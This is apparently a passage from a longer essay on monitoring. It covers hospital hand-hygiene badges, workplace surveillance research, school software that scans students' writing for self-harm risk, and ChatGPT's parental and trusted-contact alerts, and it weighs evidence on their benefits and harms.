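Hospital staff often clean their hands fewer than half the times they should, and patients can catch infections as a result. *Motivating process compliance through individual electronic monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units that gave caregivers badges with radio tags. A system used the badges to record whether each caregiver used a soap or sanitiser dispenser when entering and leaving a patient's room. The research covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University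 in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

The badges improved hand-washing for more than a year and a half, with a peak in month 20, according to KevinMD (2018), a website for medical writing. Three years into the project, hand-washing had fallen back to its first-month level, although the researchers calculated that it would take ten years of decline to lose the whole gain. Staff without badges did not change their habits, so a general hygiene campaign is unlikely to explain the improvement.

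Some units later stopped monitoring individuals, and Staats and colleagues were surprised to find that compliance there fell below its level before the badges. This is a hidden cost of control that the game could not reveal, because it appeared only after the control ended. Perhaps nurses who used to wash their hands to protect patients had come to do it because of the badge, and lost that reason when the badge was removed. But the researchers did not choose at random which units stopped monitoring. A unit that drops its badges may have new managers or too few staff, and either could make hand-washing worse.

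For tuberculosis, a slump after monitoring ends might not matter much, because the treatment ends too. It would matter for HIV or high blood pressure, where patients need to take pills for the rest of their lives. A clinic that gave such patients a pillbox for six months to build the habit could leave some of them worse off than before. The researchers said managers can't just "monitor and forget". According to UCLA Anderson Review, they concluded that electronic monitoring has to fit into a wider system that includes norms, culture and leadership.

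The badges also recorded only a proxy for proper hand hygiene. A nurse who tapped the dispenser and rubbed her hands for one second would count as compliant, just like a colleague who cleaned them properly.

### What monitoring does across many workplaces

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, suggest that the hospital badges did better than most workplace monitoring. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found practically no relation between electronic monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Monitored workers reported slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10). They also broke rules a little more often (0.09), for example by taking overly long breaks or working slowly on purpose.

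These effects are small. If a company monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 54% of the monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. Many of the studies are surveys, so cause and effect may also run the other way. For example, an employer may install cameras because staff steal from the warehouse, and a survey would then find more theft where there are more cameras.

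Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and likewise found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took. Workers had a better opinion of it when employers were open about it and made it less invasive.

Monitoring can work even though its average effect is about zero. Hand-washing is a simple action that a badge can count, and most staff agree they ought to do it. Much other work is harder to count, and people who know what the system counts may neglect the rest. A call-centre worker whose software times her calls can handle more by hanging up on people with difficult problems. Pill-taking is more like hand-washing, though the pillboxes that improved the records in China and South Africa did not improve patients' health.

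### A person or an algorithm?

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments with about 3,500 people, in which participants accepted tracking by an algorithm more readily than tracking by a person. In one experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them while they took a test. Both versions promised the same improvement and sent feedback by text message, but an algorithm analysed the data in one and a person analysed it in the other. About 79% of the students chose the version with the algorithm.

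In another experiment, 215 business students rated two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a human analyst examined data from a badge that tracked their social interactions at work. On a scale from 1 to 7, their likelihood of accepting was 3.5 with the algorithm and 2.7 with the human analyst. They expected to worry less about other people's opinions and feel a little freer with the algorithm.

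Both ratings are below the middle of the scale, so the students weren't keen on either badge. When Raveendhran and Fast added a third company with no monitoring, people liked that one best. In a further experiment, 1,063 adults imagined working for a consulting firm. The share who liked their situation was 82% among those who weren't monitored, 47% among those tracked by an algorithm and about 41% among those tracked by a person. Replacing the person with an algorithm raised that share far less than removing the monitoring did.

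Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the opposite preference. They had 157 students think up ideas for a theme park in groups on a video call. After three minutes, each group got a message that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. The message came from either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", which was really another account on the call. Each student then worked alone on ideas for rides and other attractions. Students monitored by the supposed AI averaged 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the research assistant. When asked for feedback on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, as did 7% of the other group.

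The research assistant had spoken to the students in person, while the AI had sent text, so a friendly voice might explain the difference. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people, this time making both observers silent accounts that sent written messages. The gap shrank, but the AI group still produced fewer ideas, 6.2 compared with 7.7. Participants also felt less free under the AI. Feeling less free was associated with more criticism but not with fewer ideas, so the AI group may have produced fewer ideas for another reason, such as unease or distraction.

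Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people expect a human observer to understand what they mean and make allowances, but expect software to misread them. They quote a student who tried "to become like a mannequin" when software monitored her exams, because she feared it would mistake an ordinary movement for cheating.

Both pairs of researchers also tested whether the purpose of the monitoring matters. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling things by phone while a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls, either to evaluate them or to help them develop. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed people to imagine wearing a tracking badge. Their company would use the data either to make decisions about staff or only to give them feedback for their own development.

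| Purpose | Wish to quit, algorithm against human (Schlund and Zitek) | Willingness to accept, algorithm against human (Raveendhran and Fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or decisions | 5.20 against 4.92 | 2.91 against 2.59 |
| Help with development | 4.34 against 4.55 | 3.28 against 2.81 |

People preferred monitoring that was meant to help them, whether a person or an algorithm did it. But the purpose of the monitoring doesn't explain why the two papers' findings on algorithms differ. In Schlund and Zitek's experiment, people reacted worse to the algorithm than to the human only when the monitoring was used to evaluate them. In that case they expected to feel less free under the algorithm, a difference that was probably not due to chance, though the difference in their wish to quit could be. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiment, people preferred the algorithm even when the company would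 use the data against them.

The results may depend more on what the observer saw. The badges in Raveendhran and Fast's experiments recorded whom people talked to all day, and in the human version a person would also read the records. In Schlund and Zitek's experiments, the observer judged how well someone had sold a product or whether a group was trying hard enough. A worker might reasonably not want any person to know how often she chats by the coffee machine, yet want a person to decide whether she handled a rude customer well. If so, people prefer software when they fear embarrassment and a person when they fear being misunderstood.

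Patients can have both fears. A woman may want software rather than a nurse to check a video of her in her nightdress, but want a nurse to listen when she explains why her pillbox record looks wrong.

Newer evidence comes from people whom software monitors in their actual jobs. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) analysed three rounds of survey answers from 435 Europeans who do small paid tasks online. Workers under more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, felt less fairly treated and worried more about privacy, and these attitudes influenced whether they complied, changed their behaviour or resisted. The effects were stronger where the surveillance ignored the context of their work, as Schlund and Zitek's explanation would predict. But a survey can't rule out that distrustful workers simply notice surveillance more.

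Attitudes to algorithms may also have changed. Schlund and Zitek point out that they ran their experiments before the public could use ChatGPT. Many people now talk to chatbots that respond to context and appear to understand them, so they may be less afraid that software will misread them. They may also be more worried about being judged by it, which would remove the advantage that Raveendhran and Fast found.

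### Patients, children and people in distress

The agent in Falk and Kosfeld's game punishes a distrustful principal by keeping points for himself. A patient who skips his pills to spite a nurse mostly harms himself, so there is less reason to expect resentment to reduce pill-taking. But he can also withhold information the nurse needs from him, such as side effects or that he has started drinking again, and no device can set a minimum for how much he tells her. Monitoring may therefore make a patient less candid, an effect that none of these experiments measured and that a calendar of doses would not show.

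Patients and nurses also have months to get to know each other, whereas an agent in the game can judge whether the principal distrusts him only by the minimum the principal sets. The Ethiopian patient whose nurse phoned about a missed dose could judge the pillbox by the call, and he concluded that the nurse cared. He might have concluded the opposite if a bad-tempered nurse had used the same box.

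Experiments on adults are a poor guide to children. Nobody thinks that a mother insults her three-year-old by holding his hand near a road, and a child can't quit his family as a worker can quit a job. In a 1975 experiment by Lepper and Greene, which Schlund and Zitek cite, preschoolers tried a new activity, and the researchers told some of them that a camera would monitor how they did. Two weeks later, in their ordinary classroom, those children showed less interest in the activity than the others. This resembles what happened on the hospital wards after the badges were removed. But the experiment concerned play, and a parent may not mind if knowing that someone is watching makes a teenager lose interest in something dangerous.

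The experiments are least informative about people in distress, because their participants were calm and had little to lose. A drop in good will that matters in a game for money would be worth accepting to reach a suicidal person in time. But a suicidal person may also decide to say nothing because of who might find out, and then no system can detect the danger. Small average effects are not very reassuring here, because silencing one person in fifty would barely change an average, and that person may be the one who most needed help.

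## School software that scans students' writing

Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what students write and search for on school accounts and devices, looking for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Demand grew during the pandemic, when nearly every child got a school laptop or tablet. Federal law already required schools to block some websites, but *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) points out that the scanning software is more invasive than a filter, because it traces worrying words to a particular student and shows them to staff.

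About 1,500 school districts, with some 6 million students, use Gaggle, according to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. GoGuardian Beacon is a similar product from another company.

### From a sentence to a phone call

Suppose a girl writes in a Google document at eleven at night that she wants to die. Gaggle scans the document because it is in her school account, even if she is using her own computer. If the software flags the passage, a Gaggle employee decides whether it is a false alarm. If it isn't, according to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, a second employee studies the context and decides how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school if the matter can wait. If the girl seems to be in immediate danger, Gaggle phones school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check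 on her.

The school then has to decide whether to tell her parents. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye about receiving three or four alerts a month. The district contacted the parents immediately in about half the cases.

Gaggle scanned nearly 6.9 billion items in the 2024–25 school year, and its employees reviewed more than 8.7 million of them, according to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025). The employees passed 482,203 incidents on to schools, about one for every 18 items they reviewed. Without this review, school staff would have had to sort through far more flagged items.

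Beacon leaves more decisions to schools. GoGuardian's *Back-to-School Best Practices* (2026) lists five categories of alert, including "self-harm", "threats and violence" and "active planning". Each school chooses which categories to switch on, which staff to notify during the day and at night, and whether to notify parents. Some schools pay for a round-the-clock service, in which GoGuardian employees review active planning alerts and contact the people on the school's list.

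O'Daffer and colleagues studied the websites of 14 companies that sell software for scanning students' writing. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, wherever they are. Only six mentioned human reviewers, although the researchers seem to have missed Gaggle's reviewers. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they contact the police after hours if they think it necessary. Four companies give individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score, which resembles a clinic's forecast of which patients will miss doses.

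The software also covers more and more of what students write. GoGuardian (2026) announced that Beacon could scan school email and Google Docs even when students use their own phones. From late July 2026, Beacon would also show schools what students type to AI chatbots and what the chatbots reply.

### How often the alerts are right

Bryan and Lurye learned what sets off Gaggle's alerts partly by accident. They asked Vancouver's school district for records, and the district sent them links to almost 3,500 student documents with names still in them and no password protection. Students had written about depression, addiction and eating disorders. One had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her. The district apologised, and Gaggle now requires a login to view the screenshots after 72 hours. The company says it leaves them open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones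 at night can respond quickly.

Between October 2023 and October 2024, the software flagged nearly 2,200 Vancouver students, about 10% of the total, including about one in four at the district's arts school. Many alerts were serious, but one was about an essay on the importance of consent, and another was about a goofy chat between friends. A student at the arts school had to go to the principal's office because she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene.

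Lawrence, Kansas, has better figures on false alarms. Lurye (2025) analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the school district there over ten months (*Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Associated Press). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and over 200 were false alarms from homework. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The software also deleted photography students' pictures that it had classed as nudity, and the students had to use their own backups to show that it was wrong.

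Gaggle says its employees review every alert before it reaches a school, so these errors got past a person as well as the software. A reviewer who sees a dark passage may have no way of knowing that the teacher asked for a horror story.

Still, getting more than a third of alerts right is fairly good for a system that looks for something rare. The software flagged over 400 incidents that staff in Lawrence took seriously, and officials said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But nobody knows how many students in danger it missed, and the companies do not publish their rates of false alarms.

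Other schools get far more alerts than they can look into. New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, uses a free version of the program Bark. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, or at least 500 per student.

Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, sees some value even in false alarms, because they give her a chance to meet students she doesn't know. The mistaken phone calls in Shenzhen similarly gave tuberculosis patients a chance to mention side effects. But a false alarm is useful only if the person who responds is there to help.

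### Arrests, hospitals and outing

In August 2023, classmates in a school chat in Tennessee teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she made a joke about killing Mexicans. The scanning software Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and had a psychologist evaluate her.

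Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A teacher who overheard the joke might have recognised it as one and dealt with it herself, but officials had much less room to use their judgement once the software had shown it to them in writing.

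Alerts about suicide can also bring in the police. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law for people who may be a danger to themselves or others. These were probably the more serious alerts, since Vancouver, a much smaller district, had alerts about 2,200 students in a single year. Some of the children may have needed to be in hospital, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a great many children remember being examined involuntarily as traumatic and damaging. A child who goes through this after writing about her feelings may well decide not to write about them again.

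Adults can also learn more from alerts than they need to know. Bryan and Lurye found at least six Vancouver students whose writing may have revealed to staff that they were gay or transgender, or were struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family.

Even an accurate alert can harm a student. If a boy writes that he wants to hurt himself because his parents hate gay people, the software should flag it, and a counsellor would normally phone his parents. But telling them what he wrote may make his home more dangerous for him. Better software would not solve this problem, because someone who knows the boy has to decide what to tell his family.

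### Students reached in time

Littleton, a school district in Colorado, lost six students to suicide in four years. In EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District's Warning System* (2025), a district employee recalls asking after each death whether staff could have known sooner. When the pandemic closed schools, staff could no longer notice changes in students they saw in the hallways, so they relied mainly on online activity to find those who were struggling. The district now has a full-time employee who investigates alerts.

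Staff in other districts also describe students they would otherwise have missed. The anonymous counsellor in Vancouver said that families often don't know their child is in trouble, and that an alert makes it possible to get them help. Despite the useless alerts in New Franklin, a technology director there said the software had identified some students who may have considered self-harm and connected them with someone who could help.

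We should believe these accounts about what counsellors learned from the alerts. A counsellor knows whether she was already aware that a student was in distress, and if she wasn't, the alert gave her important information. But she can't know whether the student would have died without it.

Companies that sell this software claim to know how many students it has protected. GoGuardian (2025) estimated that Beacon had "prevented" 18,623 students from physical harm, but according to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students about whom it had notified schools. The estimate therefore counts these students as protected whether or not anyone responded to the alerts. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF calls the measures behind this figure shaky and says the company designed them itself.

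Independent evidence is scarce. For *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed parents, advocates and school staff. According to K-12 Dive, they concluded that the tools could help prevent suicide, but interviewees worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy. The researchers found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and no comprehensive research on the tools' effect on youth suicide prevention.

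A later study, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, compared 65 counties where schools had used Beacon for a sustained period with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in population and region. GoGuardian (2025) uses "we" when describing the analysis, so the company seems to have taken part in it.

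The researchers treat the gap as a possible effect of Beacon because the two groups started out alike. But districts that buy such software may also hire more counsellors, and the pandemic affected counties differently. The gap also looks too large for software alone to explain. County figures include young people who have left school and those whose schools don't use Beacon. If half of a county's young people were in Beacon schools, the software would have to prevent more than half of the suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26%. The researchers say they can draw only limited conclusions about cause and effect.

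The software costs money that schools could spend on people. Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three years, about the cost of one extra counsellor. As with the pillboxes, somebody also needs time to respond to the alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

### What students stop writing

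Owasso, a school district in Oklahoma, had used Gaggle for years before Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers, found out. He asked the district to let his daughter Zoe bring her own laptop to school, and it refused. Zoe then stopped looking up anything personal on her school computer, even questions about her period, because she didn't want the office to call her in. "I was too scared to be curious", she said.

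Many families know as little as the Reilands did. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, found large gaps between what teachers said schools told families about monitoring and what parents and students remembered being told. Parents and students were most comfortable with monitoring during school hours, but it often continued after school.

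Schools cannot count the searches and messages that students decide against. If alerts fall, students may be happier, or they may have learned what not to type. The Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". The easiest workaround is to use a personal phone and account, where the school usually sees nothing. Students whose only computer comes from the school can't do this, and O'Daffer and colleagues suspect that schools therefore monitor poorer students more heavily.

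The software can also make a teacher break a promise. In Durham, a teacher gave students an assignment related to mental health and promised one of them confidentiality. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private the student had disclosed. Glenn Thompson, a classmate, said nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known the school was trying out Gaggle. Most staff in the district had found the software helpful, but in 2023 the school board voted to stop using it, partly because it could damage students' relationships with adults.

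American teachers could never promise students complete secrecy, because the law requires them to report suspected child abuse. But a teacher can explain this before a student starts talking, and if she has to report something, she can tell the student what will happen next. Teachers in Durham could do neither, because they didn't know about the software. Now that they know, an honest teacher would have to warn the class that an essay about their feelings might go to the principal, and some students would choose a less personal subject, such as their holidays.

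Students can also use the monitoring to ask for help. In Highline, near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a school account so that Gaggle would pass them to a staff member. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, said the student knew that this person was reading them. Perhaps writing felt safer than asking in person. The arrangement would pass Baier's test because the student knew who was reading and relied on that person's help, whereas the Durham student did not know that anyone else was reading.

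Patterson argues that school computers are not the place for unlimited self-exploration, and that a school will be liable if a student makes a threat on one. That is a fair description of a school email account, and adults accept something similar at work. The argument is harder to defend when the school has given a child her only computer, or when a teacher has asked her to write about her private life.

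### The Lawrence lawsuit

Students at Lawrence High School have mounted the most organised resistance. Editors of the school newspaper, The Budget, negotiated for months with administrators over Gaggle, which could scan their notes and confidential reporting. The administrators agreed to exempt student journalists. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the district, alleging that it had violated their privacy and the freedom of the press and had never honoured the exemption.

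While the case was under way, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar service, ManagedMethods, without announcing it. Student journalists asked for the contracts and internal messages about the switch and waited months for a proper answer. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a federal judge found the district had not acted in good faith. In the summer of 2026, the judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees.

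That ruling was about public records. The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful, and a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027. K-12 Dive reports that RAND advised districts to consult their communities about such software and tell students and parents that they use it. O'Daffer and colleagues go further, suggesting that schools might need families to opt in before monitoring students outside school hours. Under either policy, the Reilands would have been told about Gaggle, but only the opt-in policy would have let them refuse to have Zoe monitored in the evenings.

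## Chatbot alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A girl who no longer feels safe writing private thoughts on her school laptop may type them to a chatbot on her own phone. About two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have used a chatbot, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a report by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. They named ChatGPT far more often than any other. Since September 2025, its maker, OpenAI, has offered to alert a parent if a teenager's messages suggest something is seriously wrong.

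### From a message to an alert

OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. One invites the other, who has to accept. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a teenager can link to only one parent at a time and can end the link at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

Suppose a 15-year-old whose account is linked to a parent's tells OpenAI's chatbot that he wants to die. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists some of its tools, including blocklists, language models that reason about text, and classifiers, which sort text into categories. If the software flags the boy's messages, specially trained reviewers look at them. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts his parent by email, text message or phone notification, and aims to do so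 within an hour.

The reviewers matter because suicidal messages are rare. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a million linked teenagers would include 1,500 such users a week. Suppose the software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others (both rates are invented). It would flag 1,350 teenagers in danger and almost 10,000 who were not, so without review about seven out of eight alerts would be false alarms.

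Parents learn very little from an alert. It states the type of concern and may suggest where to find support, but it does not quote the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not supply a transcript. One alert that Common Sense Media received during testing described "a prompt from your child" that "may be related to suicide or self-harm".

School staff who get an alert from Gaggle can read what the student wrote. OpenAI's alerts tell parents that their child is in trouble but not why, which better protects a boy who wants to hurt himself because his parents hate gay people. They will probably ask him why, though, and he may not have an answer ready. Common Sense Media complains that the alerts are hard to act on because they don't give the time of the conversation. OpenAI could add the time without revealing much. Adding what the child said would help some parents, but it would also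 reveal things that some children have good reason to hide from theirs.

### More topics and more recipients

OpenAI introduced the alerts on 29 September 2025, at first only for self-harm. Its announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that it is better to alert a parent "than to stay silent". Meta has since introduced self-harm alerts for parents too.

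In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it banned their linked teenager's account for violent activity. It said the notices were not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Unlike the self-harm alerts, they come after the company has decided that the teenager broke its rules and has closed the account.

OpenAI then released ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, and applies it automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its software judges to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised extra alerts about eating disorders, and these alerts began on 10 September. The other protections still apply to teenagers without a linked parent, but OpenAI sends no alerts about them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the product to be safe even for these teenagers.

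According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, an adult user can name one other adult, such as a friend or a sister, to receive alerts about them. That person has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and encourages the user to reach out to them directly. IT Brief UK reports that ChatGPT also suggests ways to start that conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which again includes nothing from the user's chat.

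The trusted-contact arrangement does well on Baier's test because users choose the contact, can remove that person at any time, and are told before an alert goes out, which gives them a chance to break the news themselves. OpenAI's help page for parents doesn't mention warning teenagers before their parents are alerted.

The contact's first words could still undo some of this. OpenAI tells contacts they can start with something general, such as "You have not seemed like yourself lately". This is gentle, but the user knows that a notice may have gone out and might prefer the contact to say they received one.

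### Families who found out afterwards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents later found months of his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, his mother said in a television interview that the chatbot knew he was suicidal and had a plan, but that it "doesn't do anything".

Laura Reiley described a different case in The New York Times in 2025. Her daughter Sophie, 29, was seeing a therapist but had told ChatGPT that she had not opened up to anyone about her suicidal thoughts. About two months before she died, Sophie told her parents that she was suicidal. They discovered only months after her death how much more she had told the chatbot.

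Other families have sued OpenAI, which by October 2026 faced at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fed users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler, 2026). A court has combined some of these cases into a single proceeding in California. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts come out (*An update on our mental health-related work*, OpenAI, 2026).

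These deaths make a strong case for alerts. Unlike a chatbot, a parent can stay with a child all night, lock away the medicines and drive him to a hospital. We usually trust a friend we confide in not to act without asking us, but most of us would forgive one who phoned our parents because she thought we might die that night. Before the alerts existed, a teenager could describe a suicide plan to ChatGPT and be sure that it would not tell his family or friends.

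Failing to send a needed alert can also do far more harm than sending a false one. A false alarm may give a family an awkward evening and leave a teenager angry for a week, but a child may die if the chatbot misses a real crisis. A parent could reasonably accept ten false alarms, or a hundred, for one warning that came in time.

That reasoning is weaker if the parent is part of the danger. It also assumes that alerts arrive when they should and that teenagers keep telling the chatbot how they feel.

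### Four alerts in three months

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts between July and September 2026. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates but says it has full editorial independence.

For one test, staff created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who cut herself, and two teenagers, aged 16 and 17, with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert, although every one included explicit disclosures.

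In the other test, staff spent several weeks working through long lists of prompts about many mental health conditions. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

| Test | Prompts (number calling for a crisis resource) | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | None |
| One linked account, before ChatGPT for Teens | 990 (541) | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
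| One linked account, after ChatGPT for Teens | 450 (251) | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

News reports concentrated on the last row, where 450 prompts produced two alerts. All 450 prompts came from one account, and a parent doesn't need 251 separate warnings about the same child, so an alert rate below 1% makes the system look worse than it was. In that test, the imaginary parent was alerted once about self-harm and once about disordered eating, both times fairly quickly. The new accounts are more worrying because their parents received no alerts.

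Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on how much a teenager has written about such subjects over time than on how serious any one message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without setting off an alert. That example is an inference, since the accounts Common Sense Media describes were either new or already full of crisis messages. Its explanation fits the results, but the two groups of accounts also differed in other ways. For example, the account that produced the later alerts was paid, and the new accounts were free.

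OpenAI's main objection, reported in Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), is that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The company told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts*, 2026) that it checks the parent's identity before linking accounts, which can take several hours, and asked what would happen if it connected a teenager to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor". Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, the approximate time OpenAI had given it, and stood by its findings.

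Both sides may be right, and settling the dispute requires knowing how many accounts "some" means. Ten accounts that had been linked long enough but sent no alert would be much stronger evidence of a fault than two. The delay should matter little to a family that linked its accounts months ago. But OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page only after the test, so a parent who had linked accounts in a panic before then would not have known that the alerts weren't working yet.

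Eating-disorder alerts did not exist before 10 September, so any earlier test of those characters was bound to fail. The suicidal 14-year-old character lived with an abusive father after her mother's death. The tester wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me". Common Sense Media counts the absence of an alert as a failure, but an alert might have gone to the father she feared. A hotline or a child protection worker would be a safer recipient, but a parental alert goes only to the linked adult.

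All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the test provides no evidence about how the alerts work in other countries or languages. When Common Sense Media's testers made similar disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT and far fewer conversations about unrelated subjects, such as algebra, to sort through.

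### When no alert comes

On most days, a parent who has signed up for alerts receives none. Her son may be fine, but the software may also have missed a worrying message, a reviewer may have dismissed one, the accounts may not have finished linking, or he may have been using a different chatbot.

He may also have a second ChatGPT account with a false age. Common Sense Media's staff sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said the user was 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The company told Fried that it uses several signals to estimate a user's age and can take up to two weeks to do so.

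Unlike the clinics whose pillboxes sent a daily "heartbeat", a parent gets no regular sign that ChatGPT's alerts are working.

An alert system that misses most cases could still save lives if parents stay as watchful as before. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers with linked accounts are suicidal and that their parents would notice 400 of them unaided. If alerts reach the parents of one in five, whether or not they had already noticed, the number of parents who know rises to 520. But if parents relax because they have received no alert, and notice only 200 on their own, the total falls to 360, below the 400 who would have known without alerts. With these invented numbers, the alerts do harm if parents notice fewer than 250 unaided.

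Nobody knows where real families fall in this range. *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many families have linked accounts or how often the system fails to send an alert it should have sent. OpenAI does warn parents on a help page that the alerts are "not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns, but a parent can easily forget this after six months without an alert.

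Many parents were not talking with their children about AI safety to begin with. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever done so.

### How parents come to know things

Psychologists used to measure parental monitoring by asking how much parents knew about their children's friends, whereabouts and spending. Children whose parents knew a lot got into less trouble, so researchers recommended closer monitoring. Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out in *Parental Monitoring* (2000) that these studies had measured what parents knew but not how they knew it.

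A study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents compared three possible sources of parents' knowledge about their children's activities: what the child volunteered, what the parents asked, and rules that required the child to report. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what children chose to tell them. Children who felt controlled tended to be doing worse. A father who knows where his daughter was on Friday may seem vigilant when she simply told him.

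The study collected data at a single point in time, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A boy who spent Friday shoplifting will probably tell his parents less about his day than one who was at football practice, so good behaviour may be as much a cause of openness as a result of it. Parents also influence how much a child tells them, for instance by how they reacted last time.

Later research qualifies the finding. Laird, Marrero and Sentse (2010), in *Revisiting Parental Monitoring*, found that parents' questions were associated with less antisocial behaviour among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised. Asking may help most when parents have few other ways to find out. But Hawk and colleagues (2013), in *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For*, followed 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents and found that when teenagers felt their parents were invading their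 privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. The teenagers' increased secrecy partly explained this for mothers.

Apps that let parents read messages or track a phone seem to provoke the same resentment. In *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted about 37 such apps. Of these reviews, 76% gave one star, and many reviewers said the app had damaged their relationship with their parents. The true share of unhappy children is probably lower, because people who are content with an app rarely review it.

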